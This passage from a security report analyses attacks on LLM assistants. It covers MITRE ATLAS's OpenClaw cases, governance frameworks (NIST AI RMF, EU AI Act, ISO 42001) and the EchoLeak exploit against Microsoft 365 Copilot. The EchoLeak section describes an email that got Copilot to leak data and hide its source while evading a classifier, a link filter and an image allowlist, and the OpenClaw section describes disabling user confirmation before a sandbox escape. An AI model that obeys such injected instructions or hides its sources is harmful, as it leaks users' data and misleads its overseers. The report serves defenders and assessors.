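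MITRE calls the cases "critical incidents", but researchers found or demonstrated all four, and MITRE reports no victims. PromptRiskDB's copy labels the first case an exercise. The exposed interfaces belonged to real installations, so attackers had a real opportunity even where the attack was a demonstration. The cases are good evidence that these sequences work on OpenClaw, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals have tried them.

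### Recurring techniques and chokepoints

Three kinds of technique recurred in the graph: direct and indirect prompt injection; AI agent tool invocation, in which the attacker gets the agent to use its tools; and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them "chokepoints" that attackers rely on, while the investigation itself uses the milder word "common".

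A chokepoint in the strict sense is a step that every path to the harm must include, so blocking it stops every attack. Blocking a common technique may not, because some attacks may avoid it and an attacker who finds it blocked may have a substitute. In MITRE's summaries, three of the four cases involve instructions to the model. The fourth, the one-click takeover, abuses the connection between a web browser and OpenClaw's local gateway, the component that passes messages to the agent. A perfect defence against prompt injection would therefore have blocked three of the four recorded paths, but not the one-click takeover, which was the fastest.

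The three-out-of-four figure also comes from published demonstrations, all on one product within ten days. Researchers probably look first at what is new about a product, which in an agent is its tools and its tendency to follow instructions in text. MITRE suggests using the most frequent techniques to identify the most likely vulnerabilities, and maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood. With four cases, this is a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

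Tool invocation is nevertheless a good place for a control, because an attacker who wants to do damage through an agent has to get it to act, however the malicious instructions are worded. MITRE's recommended mitigations include restricting the agent's use of tools on untrusted data. At the engineering firm, the software around the model could require approval for outgoing mail whenever the context contains text from an outside sender. This would stop the price list from leaving whether the instruction was in white text, an attachment or a calendar invitation. It would also make the assistant less convenient, because replying to suppliers is one of its main jobs, and employees who have to approve every reply may stop reading the requests.

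A chokepoint can also guide monitoring and testing. A log of every tool call, with the text in the context at the time, would help with three of the four OpenClaw cases. A red team with one day could try several ways of planting an instruction that gets the agent to misuse a tool, instead of testing each technique in the matrix once.

Configuration changes, a recurring technique, are harder to deal with. In February 2026, MITRE's table of techniques and mitigations listed their mitigation as "Still Under Investigation". It had the same entry for malicious links and sandbox escape, so all three main steps of the one-click takeover lacked a mitigation in ATLAS. Defenders who used only the matrix's mitigations would have found no advice on configuration changes, but they could still check whether their version was affected by the underlying flaw, which is listed in the public catalogue of software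 vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-25253. A sensible design would also prevent the agent from changing the settings that turn off user confirmation.

### Which techniques were new

MITRE reports discovering seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". It also reports that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim unless "new" means new to the catalogue.

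The recurring techniques were not among the seven new ones. The September 2025 release notes already list configuration changes and tool invocation, and they add triggered injection to an existing entry for prompt injection. The same release introduced memory poisoning and credential theft from an agent's configuration, both in the OpenClaw table. More plausible candidates for the seven include prompt smuggling through a public-facing application, harvesting credentials through an agent's tools, and destroying data through those tools. None of these was added in September, but some may still predate the investigation because ATLAS gained another 18 techniques in November.

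An assessor who had tested OpenClaw against the autumn 2025 matrix would therefore already have had names for the steps that recurred most. The investigation added evidence of how those steps combine. Its table grades only two kinds of technique as realized, AI supply chain compromise and exfiltration (the removal of data) through an agent's tools. It does not grade prompt injection as realized, which fits the small number of prompt injection incidents in OWASP's data.

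### What the matrix captures

Real attacks do not have to follow the order of the matrix's columns, which CyberDefenders describes reading from left to right to trace an attack from reconnaissance to impact. In the one-click takeover, the attacker first changes the agent's configuration to switch off user confirmation, and then escapes to the host computer. MITRE's table places the escape under Privilege Escalation and the configuration change under Defense Evasion, which comes later in the matrix. An assessor who needs the order of the steps has to use the case study.

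A case study can also show which steps depend on others. Switching off confirmation allowed the attacker to break out, so a defender who protects that setting does not have to make the sandbox perfect. ATLAS does not record such dependencies separately, and one step can follow another without depending on it. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group run with member companies, has a separate tool for this called Attack Flow, which the center describes as a way to turn incident evidence into connected flows.

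Each step in an attack sequence is also a chance to detect the attack. Defenders inside the firm could detect the hidden email attack when the email arrives, when the assistant retrieves it, during the search for the price list, or when the outgoing message is sent. The time available to respond varies, since the email may wait in the mailbox for a week, while the one-click takeover takes milliseconds. A log entry halfway through the takeover would help an investigator afterwards, but no analyst could read it in time to intervene, so only an automatic block could stop the takeover.

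### What the matrix leaves out

ATLAS describes attackers, so it doesn't readily cover failures that involve none. No tactic applies to the assistant's invented delivery date (LLM07:2026), because tactics are attackers' goals and nobody was attacking. The engineering firm could respond to every technique in ATLAS and still have an assistant that misinforms its staff every day.

It also has no measure of likelihood. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reports that it has responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used LLM-driven software to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA finds that these tools let attackers work faster, against more organisations and along more paths at once, but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. A matrix of techniques would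 therefore look the same before and after this change, although an organisation with a weak point has become more likely to suffer an attack on it.

ATLAS also does not assign responsibility for mitigations. In the OpenClaw table, one supply chain weakness is that the agent relies on an outside model without checking the data that shaped it. The mitigation is to control access to stored models and data but, as with poisoning in the OWASP list, a firm that rents its model could do this only through the provider. ATLAS does not describe the parts of a particular system either, which may be why OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that the project's community maintains, combines ATLAS with data flow diagrams. These show how information passes between components such as the gateway, the messaging channels and the skill registry, so readers can see where a technique could apply.

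Finally, the matrix contains only techniques that somebody has found and reported. Even the lowest maturity grade requires a working example. The 15 entries added in September 2025 describe weaknesses that agents already had, and a firm that had tested every entry in August would not have known that its results left them out.

### Why a filled cell is weak evidence of detection

Security teams often colour in a matrix to show which techniques they can detect. A green cell usually means that they have at least one detection rule, a query that searches logs and raises an alarm, labelled with that technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a method from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense for measuring how much detection a green cell represents. The method applies to ATT&CK, where detection rules are more established than for AI systems.

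The method divides each technique into implementations, which are distinct ways of carrying it out. Feffer's example is creating a scheduled task, a job that Windows runs automatically. An attacker can do this through a command-line tool, through the PowerShell scripting language, by editing the system's registry, or with a task definition in a file. Each way leaves different traces. Implementation coverage is the share of known implementations that the rules can detect. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, coverage is 25%.

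A team's overall coverage figure can therefore change drastically depending on whether it counts techniques or implementations. Suppose a team has one rule for each of ten techniques, each technique has eight implementations, and each rule detects two of them. The team covers all ten techniques but only 20 of the 80 implementations, so it could truthfully report either 100% or 25% coverage.

Feffer also measures the quality of each signal by its robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid. A rule that matches a particular file name is not very robust, because the attacker can rename the file. Precision is how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity. The two can conflict, because an action that no attacker can avoid may also be one that employees routinely perform.

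The Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied this approach to 144 rules that use Windows Security logs. The rules were written in Sigma, an open format for sharing detection rules between products. The Center's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* concludes that technique labels alone do not show how deep or how good the coverage is. A second part examined the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. There, high coverage of techniques hid gaps in implementations and weaknesses in robustness and precision.

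Other research supports this. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024) examined rule sets from three commercial providers (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) and the public Sigma collection. It warns against relying too heavily on ATT&CK coverage to judge security, most notably because many techniques cannot realistically be turned into detection rules. An empty cell may therefore represent a technique that no rule could detect, so complete coverage is not a sensible target. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports on research into 14,652 detections, which found that 47% needed fixing and that one in three relevant ATT&CK techniques had gaps.

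The Center's method also has limits. Its catalogue of implementations comes from ATT&CK's examples and a public collection of tests, which an LLM helped break down into steps, so an implementation found in neither source does not count as a gap. The calculator works from the text of the rules, so it shows what a rule could detect if the right logs were available. A firm still has to run a test attack to find out whether the rule triggers an alert on its own systems.

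The Center's reasoning applies to ATLAS, although its numbers don't, because they concern Windows logs and ordinary intrusions. The engineering firm might write a rule that finds white text on a white background and colour in the cell for indirect prompt injection. The rule would miss the same instruction in tiny print, an attached document or an ordinary-looking sentence. Implementations are also harder to count than in Windows, because Windows offers a limited number of ways to schedule a task, but there is no obvious limit to the ways of phrasing an instruction.

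A more robust signal would be a message to an outside address soon after the assistant has read mail from a stranger, because the attacker needs the price list to leave the firm. Its precision would be poor, since the assistant does much the same thing whenever an employee answers a new customer. Adding a check for confidential attachments would reduce the false alarms, but an attacker could have the assistant copy the prices into the body of the email instead. To score such rules the way Feffer does, someone would first have to catalogue the known forms of each ATLAS technique and identify which fields in an agent's logs reveal them.

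## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act as governance frameworks

A rule that raises an alarm whenever the company assistant writes to an outside address will produce many false alarms. Someone at the engineering firm has to read them, and a manager has to decide whether the effort is worthwhile and answer for the attacks the rule misses. Governance frameworks, such as NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and the EU AI Act, deal with such decisions. The Act is law, and its Article 15 requires the makers of some AI systems to secure them.

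### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023. It has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome.

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Outcomes | Example in the company assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, responsibilities and a culture of managing risk | 6 | 19 | Senior managers take responsibility for decisions about the assistant's risks (Govern 2.3) |
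| Map | Establish what the system does, what it consists of and whom it could harm | 5 | 18 | The firm writes down how much risk it will tolerate (Map 1.5) |
| Measure | Test the system and monitor it in use | 4 | 22 | Testers try to hijack the assistant by email (Measure 2.7) |
| Manage | Decide what to do about each risk, and do it | 4 | 13 | The firm restricts the mail tool, removes it or accepts the risk (Manage 1.3) |

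NIST expects most organisations to set up Govern first, then Map, and then to move between Measure and Manage as the system changes. The functions depend on one another. Measure 2.7 concerns security and resilience "as identified in the map function", so a gap in Map carries over into the tests. If the firm's developers forget to list the assistant's memory, the testers can evaluate everything on the list without ever trying to plant a false note there.

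About half of the NIST framework's 72 outcomes call for documentation, but only Measure 2.7 mentions security by name. A firm could therefore achieve the other 71 without evaluating whether an attacker can take over its assistant.

Measure 2.7 is also weaker than Measure 2.6, on safety, under which an organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. Measure 2.7 calls only for an evaluation of security and a record of it, so an organisation that wants a security threshold has to set one itself.

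NIST is revising the framework, and version 1.0 remains current in December 2026. According to a notice now in NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These instructions do not affect Measure 2.7, but they could affect Govern 3.1, on diverse teams, and Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. If NIST deletes an outcome and renumbers the rest, "Measure 2.13" will mean something different in the new version. Separately, NIST published a concept note in April 2026 for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page.

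### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or setting. The one for generative AI, AI 600-1, dates from July 2024 and is still in force. This profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, ranging from help with chemical weapons to confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a model presents confidently.

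Prompt injection comes under the ninth risk, information security. NIST describes direct and indirect prompt injection, and notes that researchers had already used the indirect form to steal data and run malicious code. The profile lists suggested actions under the framework's outcomes. Each action has a code and a label showing which of the 12 risks it addresses. For example, MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action for Measure 2.7.

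The profile does not have actions for every outcome. The public working group behind it concentrated on governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (establishing where a text or image came from). This focus helps explain the odd mixture of actions under Measure 2.7. Two of the nine, surveying users on whether they find the system's content authentic and measuring how reliable watermarks are, would not help the engineering firm protect its price list.

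NIST also limited the profile to risks for which there was evidence in mid-2024, more than a year before MITRE and Zenity added agent techniques to ATLAS in September 2025.

### From an outcome to evidence

MS-2.7-007, which suggests red-teaming, is the most useful of the nine actions for the company assistant. The table traces Measure 2.7 to this action and then to a test. NIST's text ends at the suggested action, so the last two rows are an example of what the firm might do.

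| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Function | Measure |
| Category | Measure 2: evaluate the system for the characteristics of trustworthy AI |
| Outcome | Measure 2.7: evaluate security and resilience, and document the result |
| Suggested action | MS-2.7-007: red-team the system against prompt injection, data poisoning, model extraction and other attacks |
| Test | Send the assistant 20 emails with hidden instructions to mail out a confidential file, and ask it for a summary after each |
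| Evidence | The emails, the model's outputs, the mail tool's log, the model version, the settings and the number of successes |

The action mentions prompt injection only as an example and does not distinguish direct from indirect injection, so testing only through the chat window would satisfy it. An assessor should ask which routes into the system the testers tried.

NIST does not specify how much evidence is enough, but other outcomes in the Measure function suggest a standard. Under Measure 2.1, the organisation documents its test sets, metrics and tools. Under Measure 2.3, it tests in conditions similar to those of real use, which for the assistant means a full mailbox and a working mail tool. Measure 1.3 calls for assessors who are independent, or at least did not build the system. An assessor could not accept a policy promising regular red-teaming as evidence that the firm had tested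 the system.

NIST also wants measurements to include some indication of their uncertainty, which matters a lot in small tests. If 11 of 20 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 32% to 77%. If the firm then adds controls and all 20 attacks fail, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, because a system that lets through 14% of attacks has about a one in twenty chance of blocking 20 in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed would take 299 attempts without a success.

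These figures apply only to attacks like those in the test. A real attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version works, rather than drawing emails at random from the testers' collection. The calculation is most useful for rejecting claims based on weak evidence, such as the claim that the assistant is secure because it passed 20 tests.

The result then passes to the Manage function. Manage 1.2 covers priorities and Manage 1.3 covers responses, which include mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk. The firm could mitigate the email risk by requiring approval for outgoing mail, avoid it by removing the mail tool, or transfer some of the cost to an insurer. It documents any remaining risk under Manage 1.4.

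### Closing the gap between outcomes and controls

Measure 2.7 calls for developers to evaluate security but doesn't specify what they should build. NIST has two projects meant to connect AI to its older, more technical security publications, but neither has produced a finished document.

The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a set of 106 outcomes for protecting an organisation's computer systems in general. NIST published it as a preliminary draft, IR 8596, on 16 December 2025. Seven of its nine authors are from MITRE. The draft has three areas of focus: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. It applies these areas to the Cybersecurity Framework's existing outcomes and suggests what to consider under each, according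 to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and the project held three online working sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". An assessor can use the draft for ideas, but a mapping to it may not match the next version.

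The second project is a set of overlays for AI systems based on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system by selecting controls, filling in details it leaves open and adding guidance. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the project in August 2025, when the plan was to write implementation-focused guidelines from existing resources.

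NIST has proposed five overlays, which cover LLM assistants and other generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. For the developer overlay, NIST (2025) has suggested mapping SP 800-53 controls to its recommended practices for AI developers.

The only overlay text so far is an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast rather than write text. NIST (2026) issued it in January for discussion at a workshop and intends to use it in two later reports, IR 8605 and IR 8605A. The company assistant would need the overlays for LLM assistants and single agents, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page, updated on 20 October 2026, has no draft of either.

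The unusual title comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The overlay project was previously called COSAiS. Older documents keep their names, and Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions are unchanged for now. The new abbreviation also complicates searches of SP 800-53, where "SI" is already the code for system and information integrity controls.

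The three NIST publications differ in how precisely they describe the same safeguard. In the AI RMF, limits on the mail tool are one possible response to a poor result under Measure 2.7. Under outcome PR.AA-05 of the Cybersecurity Framework, the organisation should manage permissions according to least privilege, the principle that each user or program gets only the access it needs. In SP 800-53, control AC-6 applies this principle to users and to processes acting on their behalf. A developer can turn AC-6 into a setting that lets the assistant read the shared files but not delete them.

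SP 800-53 has a companion volume, SP 800-53A, with procedures for assessing each control. The assessor examines documents, interviews staff and tests the mechanism, then records whether the control satisfies each part of its description. The AI RMF has no comparable procedures.

### Whether ordinary security controls are enough

Both projects assume that existing security practice is a sound starting point. There is a good case for the stronger claim that it already covers LLM risks and that AI needs few controls of its own. An LLM application is software with accounts, permissions, suppliers and logs, and SP 800-53 has controls for all of them. AC-6 fits an assistant that acts for an employee, although it was not written with LLMs in mind. Eric's comparison of the OWASP mitigations also supports the claim, since six of the ten entries rely on established principles such as least privilege.

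The input-checking control in NIST SP 800-53, SI-10, works well when valid input can be clearly defined. For example, a date field can reject anything that isn't a date. But an email from a supplier may contain any sentence, so a malicious instruction can be valid input.

AC-6 has a different weakness. The assistant needs to read price lists and send mail, and the employee it works for is allowed to do both. An assessor who tested each permission separately could find nothing wrong, yet together they allow the theft. The firm needs a rule about the combination, such as blocking outgoing mail that contains confidential files whenever the context includes text from a stranger. This rule would fit under AC-4, which covers how information flows within and between systems, but nothing in AC-4 would lead a developer to think of the model's context as a place where trusted and untrusted information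 mix.

Someone who already understands an attack on an LLM can therefore usually find an ordinary control that the safeguard falls under, but having all the usual controls doesn't mean a firm is protected. NIST takes a similar position in the Generative AI Profile. It calls information security a mature field but adds that conventional practices may have to adapt, and its first example is prompt injection.

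For the assistant, a good overlay could select AC-4 and AC-6, explain why each tool needs its own permissions, and state which inputs count as untrusted. It could also cover parts that ordinary systems lack, such as the training data, test data and model weights that NIST mentions. It is not yet clear how much the overlays will add to prompt injection defences, because the two most relevant ones do not exist even as drafts.

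### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, unlike NIST's publications, imposes legal duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout their life. These systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

The article also requires providers to address, where appropriate, data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and the exploitation of flaws in the model. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but the hidden email would still fall under the general duty because a stranger is exploiting a vulnerability to change what the assistant does.

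The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose. The category covers systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, as well as AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. An assistant that summarises email and books meetings would not normally be high-risk, however easy it is to attack. It would become high-risk if the engineering firm extended it to rank job applicants.

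The duty falls on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. A company that builds a recruitment assistant for its own staff is therefore its provider, even if it rents the underlying model. The company cannot transfer its Article 15 duty to the model's supplier, but the Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs. Organisations that only use a high-risk system have lighter duties, including following the instructions, monitoring the system and reporting serious incidents.

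These rules are not yet in force. Article 15 was originally due to apply to the sensitive purposes from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. EU lawmakers have postponed the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards that are supposed to give the rules detail were late. Once the rules apply, a provider that breaks them can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the limit.)

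Article 15 is binding but no more precise than the AI RMF. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the circumstances and the risk. The missing standards therefore matter, because a provider that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised can presume that it meets the requirement. Under the Act, a poor result would create a legal problem for the provider of a high-risk system, whereas Measure 2.7 only requires a firm to document it.

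### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is voluntary like the AI RMF, but an organisation can obtain a certificate for it. It describes a management system, the arrangements an organisation uses for setting objectives, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, checking results and correcting problems. An annex lists 38 controls. The organisation decides which ones apply and justifies its choices in a statement of applicability. An outside auditor then checks whether the organisation's practice matches its documents.

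A certificate helps the engineering firm choose a model provider because it shows that an outsider has looked at how the provider manages AI. It is much weaker evidence that the model resists prompt injection, because the auditor examines whether the provider has a process for finding and treating risks and does not normally attack the model. The certificate also applies only to the part of the organisation within its stated scope, so the firm should check that the scope includes the service it is buying. Certification does not create a legal presumption that a system meets Article 15.

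### Ownership, suppliers and accepted risk

The OWASP list and ATLAS describe problems but don't assign responsibility for dealing with them, which is where governance frameworks are strongest. If the firm has achieved Govern 2.1, on roles and responsibilities, a finding about the mail tool reaches someone with the authority to change it. Manage 1.1 covers the more basic decision of whether to deploy the system at all, and Manage 2.1 calls for considering alternatives that don't use AI. For sending price lists, an ordinary form with a fixed list of recipients might do the job better than an agent.

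The NIST framework devotes two categories to suppliers, Govern 6 and Manage 3. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST warns that when a system has many outside components, it is difficult to trace a fault to any one of them. It suggests reading the documentation that comes with a model, and assessing risk again after adding retrieval or adopting a model that the original tests did not include. Reassessment is important for a firm that rents its model, because the provider may replace it with a newer version that the firm has not tested.

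The frameworks also provide a way to accept a risk openly. The profile's action MG-1.3-001 suggests mitigating, transferring or avoiding any risk above the organisation's tolerance, and documenting the reasoning for risks below it. This only works if the firm sets its tolerance before seeing the risk's score. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz scored their email attack at 10 out of 25 after the fixes. A firm with a tolerance of 12 could accept that risk, but one with a tolerance of 8 would have to do more.

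Under Measure 1.1, the organisation also documents the risks it will not or cannot measure, a step that is easy to overlook. For the assistant, this might be a sentence explaining that nobody has tested the provider's training data for poisoning. A list of passed tests would not show this gap, so the sentence may be more useful to the next assessor than several of the results.

For incident response, the profile suggests setting criteria in advance for switching a system off, and a procedure for referring incidents to whoever has the authority to do so. An employee who sees the assistant mailing out price lists after hours should already know who may disable it. Much remains unsettled when several companies are involved. NIST held a workshop on incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities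 among model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

Governance frameworks also cover harm that involves no attacker, which ATLAS largely omits. The assistant's invented delivery date counts as confabulation under the profile, and Measure 2.5 requires the firm to show that the system is valid and reliable. The profile also covers people's tendency to trust automated systems too much, which affects security directly when the main safeguard is an employee's approval. It suggests recording how often people override the system's decisions. If employees have approved all of the assistant's last 2,000 messages, the drafts may be excellent, or nobody may be reading them. The firm could check by inserting a few drafts with obvious mistakes.

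### Where the outcomes stop

This broad coverage lacks detail. Even the Generative AI Profile mentions prompt injection without describing how to test for it. A tester working from Measure 2.7 alone would not learn that a calendar invitation can carry hidden instructions, or that an attacker may target the agent's configuration. OWASP's scenarios and the ATLAS case studies provide this information.

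The flexibility of the AI RMF also makes claims about following it hard to interpret. NIST publishes a Playbook of suggestions for achieving the framework's outcomes and tells organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. A supplier that says it "follows the NIST AI RMF" may have worked through all 72 outcomes or only a handful. A customer should ask which outcomes the supplier worked through and request the security evaluation behind Measure 2.7, including its date and the system version tested.

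Governance frameworks also change slowly. NIST has been revising a text from January 2023, while MITRE has been updating ATLAS every month. Stable outcomes have advantages, since a board does not want new responsibilities every few weeks. Measure 2.7 also applies to attacks that nobody had thought of in 2023, but someone has to keep the tests used for it up to date.

NIST lists attacks separately, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them so that other documents can cite each one precisely. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

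## The EchoLeak incident seen through all three views

EchoLeak is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and messages. In early 2025, anyone who could email an employee could make Copilot leak company data, even if the employee never opened the message. The attack resembles the hidden email at the engineering firm, but Copilot is a real product, and Microsoft controlled almost every part of it. The firms whose data was at risk controlled very little of it.

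### Discovery, severity and fix

Researchers at the Israeli company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. They withheld the details until Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May. Microsoft published its advisory on CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June, and Aim published its report the same day. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. They had used the vulnerable service for about four months after Microsoft learned of the problem, with no public warning.

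Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. According to the rating details reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an attacker could work over the internet without an account or any action by the user. The potential loss of confidentiality was high, but the attack could alter little data and could not take Copilot offline. Microsoft rated the attack's complexity as low even though it had several stages, because the complexity rating concerns obstacles outside the attacker's control. Anyone who had worked out the stages could repeat them.

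The "no user interaction" rating applies only to the malicious email. EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open or click on anything harmful, but in Truesec's account, nothing leaks until the employee asks Copilot an ordinary business question. This requirement matters little to a firm whose staff use Copilot all day, but a firm that rarely used it was much safer than a score of 9.3 suggests.

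Microsoft knew of no real attacks using EchoLeak. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the advisory, lists the flaw as not exploited. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* report much the same. All three probably rely on Microsoft's investigation, so they amount to one piece of evidence. Microsoft was best placed to check because it ran the service, but outsiders cannot repeat the check.

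EchoLeak is therefore a demonstrated vulnerability and not a known theft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) overstate the case in *EchoLeak* when they call the incident the first known use of prompt injection as a weapon to steal data from a production system. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) classifies it more accurately as an exercise, its term for a demonstration by researchers. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the method as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

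### How the data got out

Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the attack from published material without repeating it. In general terms, it had five stages:

1. The attacker sent an email that read like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and the retrieval step placed the email in the context alongside internal documents.
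3. The model followed the instructions and wrote sensitive data from the context into a web address in its answer.
4. The chat window displayed the answer and automatically tried to load an image from that address.
5. The request, with the data inside it, reached the attacker's server.

Microsoft had safeguards at three of these stages. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule allowed images to load only from approved addresses. The attack evaded the classifier and the filter, then got around the browser rule by routing the request through an approved Microsoft service. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

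A deliberate attacker can study one safeguard at a time and combine whatever works. The combined attack may then succeed nearly every time until somebody fixes one of the weaknesses it uses. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is therefore misleading for such an attacker. If three safeguards each stopped 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand would get past all of them, but this assumes that they fail independently.

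Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. It was useful partly because it could read both a stranger's email and the employee's files, so removing its way to send data out would probably have reduced its usefulness the least.

### Which OWASP entries apply

Reddy and Gujral classified the steps under the 2023 edition of the OWASP list. The 2026 codes below are this report's own, based on comparing each step with the 2026 definitions.

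Three entries clearly apply. Prompt injection (LLM01:2026) gave the attacker influence over the model. Improper output handling (LLM10:2026) applies because the chat window loaded an image from an address that the model had written. Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02:2026) describes the harm. Microsoft could have prevented the disclosure by stopping either the injection or the image request.

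Another three are arguable:

- **Excessive agency (LLM03:2026).** Reddy and Gujral apply the 2023 version of this entry to the retrieval step, because Copilot mixed a stranger's email with internal material. But Copilot could read only what the employee could read, which its job required, and it could not send email by itself. Removing unnecessary permissions would have made the theft smaller without preventing it.
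- **Supply chain (LLM04:2026).** For Microsoft, EchoLeak was a flaw in its own product. A customer could reasonably record it as a fault in a service bought from outside, although OWASP wrote the entry mainly for developers who build with other people's components.
- **Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09:2026).** The retrieval step delivered the malicious text, but it did so by working normally. The entry fits better if the assessor considers it a flaw for an index to treat mail from strangers like any other document.

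The other four do not fit. Nobody tampered with training data or used the system excessively, and the stolen material was the employee's data, not the application's hidden instructions. Misinformation (LLM07:2026) comes closest to the step in which Copilot concealed its source. Reddy and Gujral filed that step mainly under overreliance, which is no longer an entry in the 2026 list. An answer can leave out a source and still be accurate, so the concealment does not fit naturally anywhere in the new list.

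One chain can therefore receive between three and six codes. An assessor should report it as a single finding with several codes, because three separate findings would make it look like Copilot had three unrelated problems.

Microsoft's own record is similarly ambiguous because its title, "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", describes the harm, while its weakness class describes the cause. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the class as command injection. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* shows that Microsoft's record listed a broader class of injection flaws by February 2026. A program that sorts incidents by harm would therefore count EchoLeak only as disclosure, even though it was a prompt injection.

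### The attack as ATLAS techniques

MITRE added EchoLeak to ATLAS as case study AML.CS0059 on 30 June 2026, a year after the disclosure. The table below matches the published account of the attack to the technique definitions in the July 2026 release of ATLAS, and does not reproduce MITRE's own list of steps. The last column lists points where a defender could intervene.

| Step | Closest technique | Maturity grade | Where a defender could detect or block it |
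|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes the email | AML.T0065, LLM prompt crafting | Realized | Nowhere, because the attacker works outside the victim's systems |
| The email reaches the mailbox | AML.T0093, prompt infiltration via public-facing application | Demonstrated | **Detect or block:** scan mail on arrival and again in storage |
| Copilot retrieves the email and obeys it | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | Demonstrated | **Block:** keep outside mail out of answers about internal matters |
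| Copilot gathers internal data | AML.T0085.000, RAG databases | Demonstrated | Narrower access limits the loss but does not break the chain |
| The answer conceals its source | AML.T0067, LLM trusted output components manipulation | Demonstrated | **Detect:** have the application, not the model, list every document in the context |
| The chat window requests an image | AML.T0077, LLM response rendering | Demonstrated | **Block:** do not load images from addresses that the model wrote |
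| An approved service passes the request on | AML.T0107, exploitation for defense evasion | Demonstrated | **Block:** approve no address that will fetch other addresses on request |

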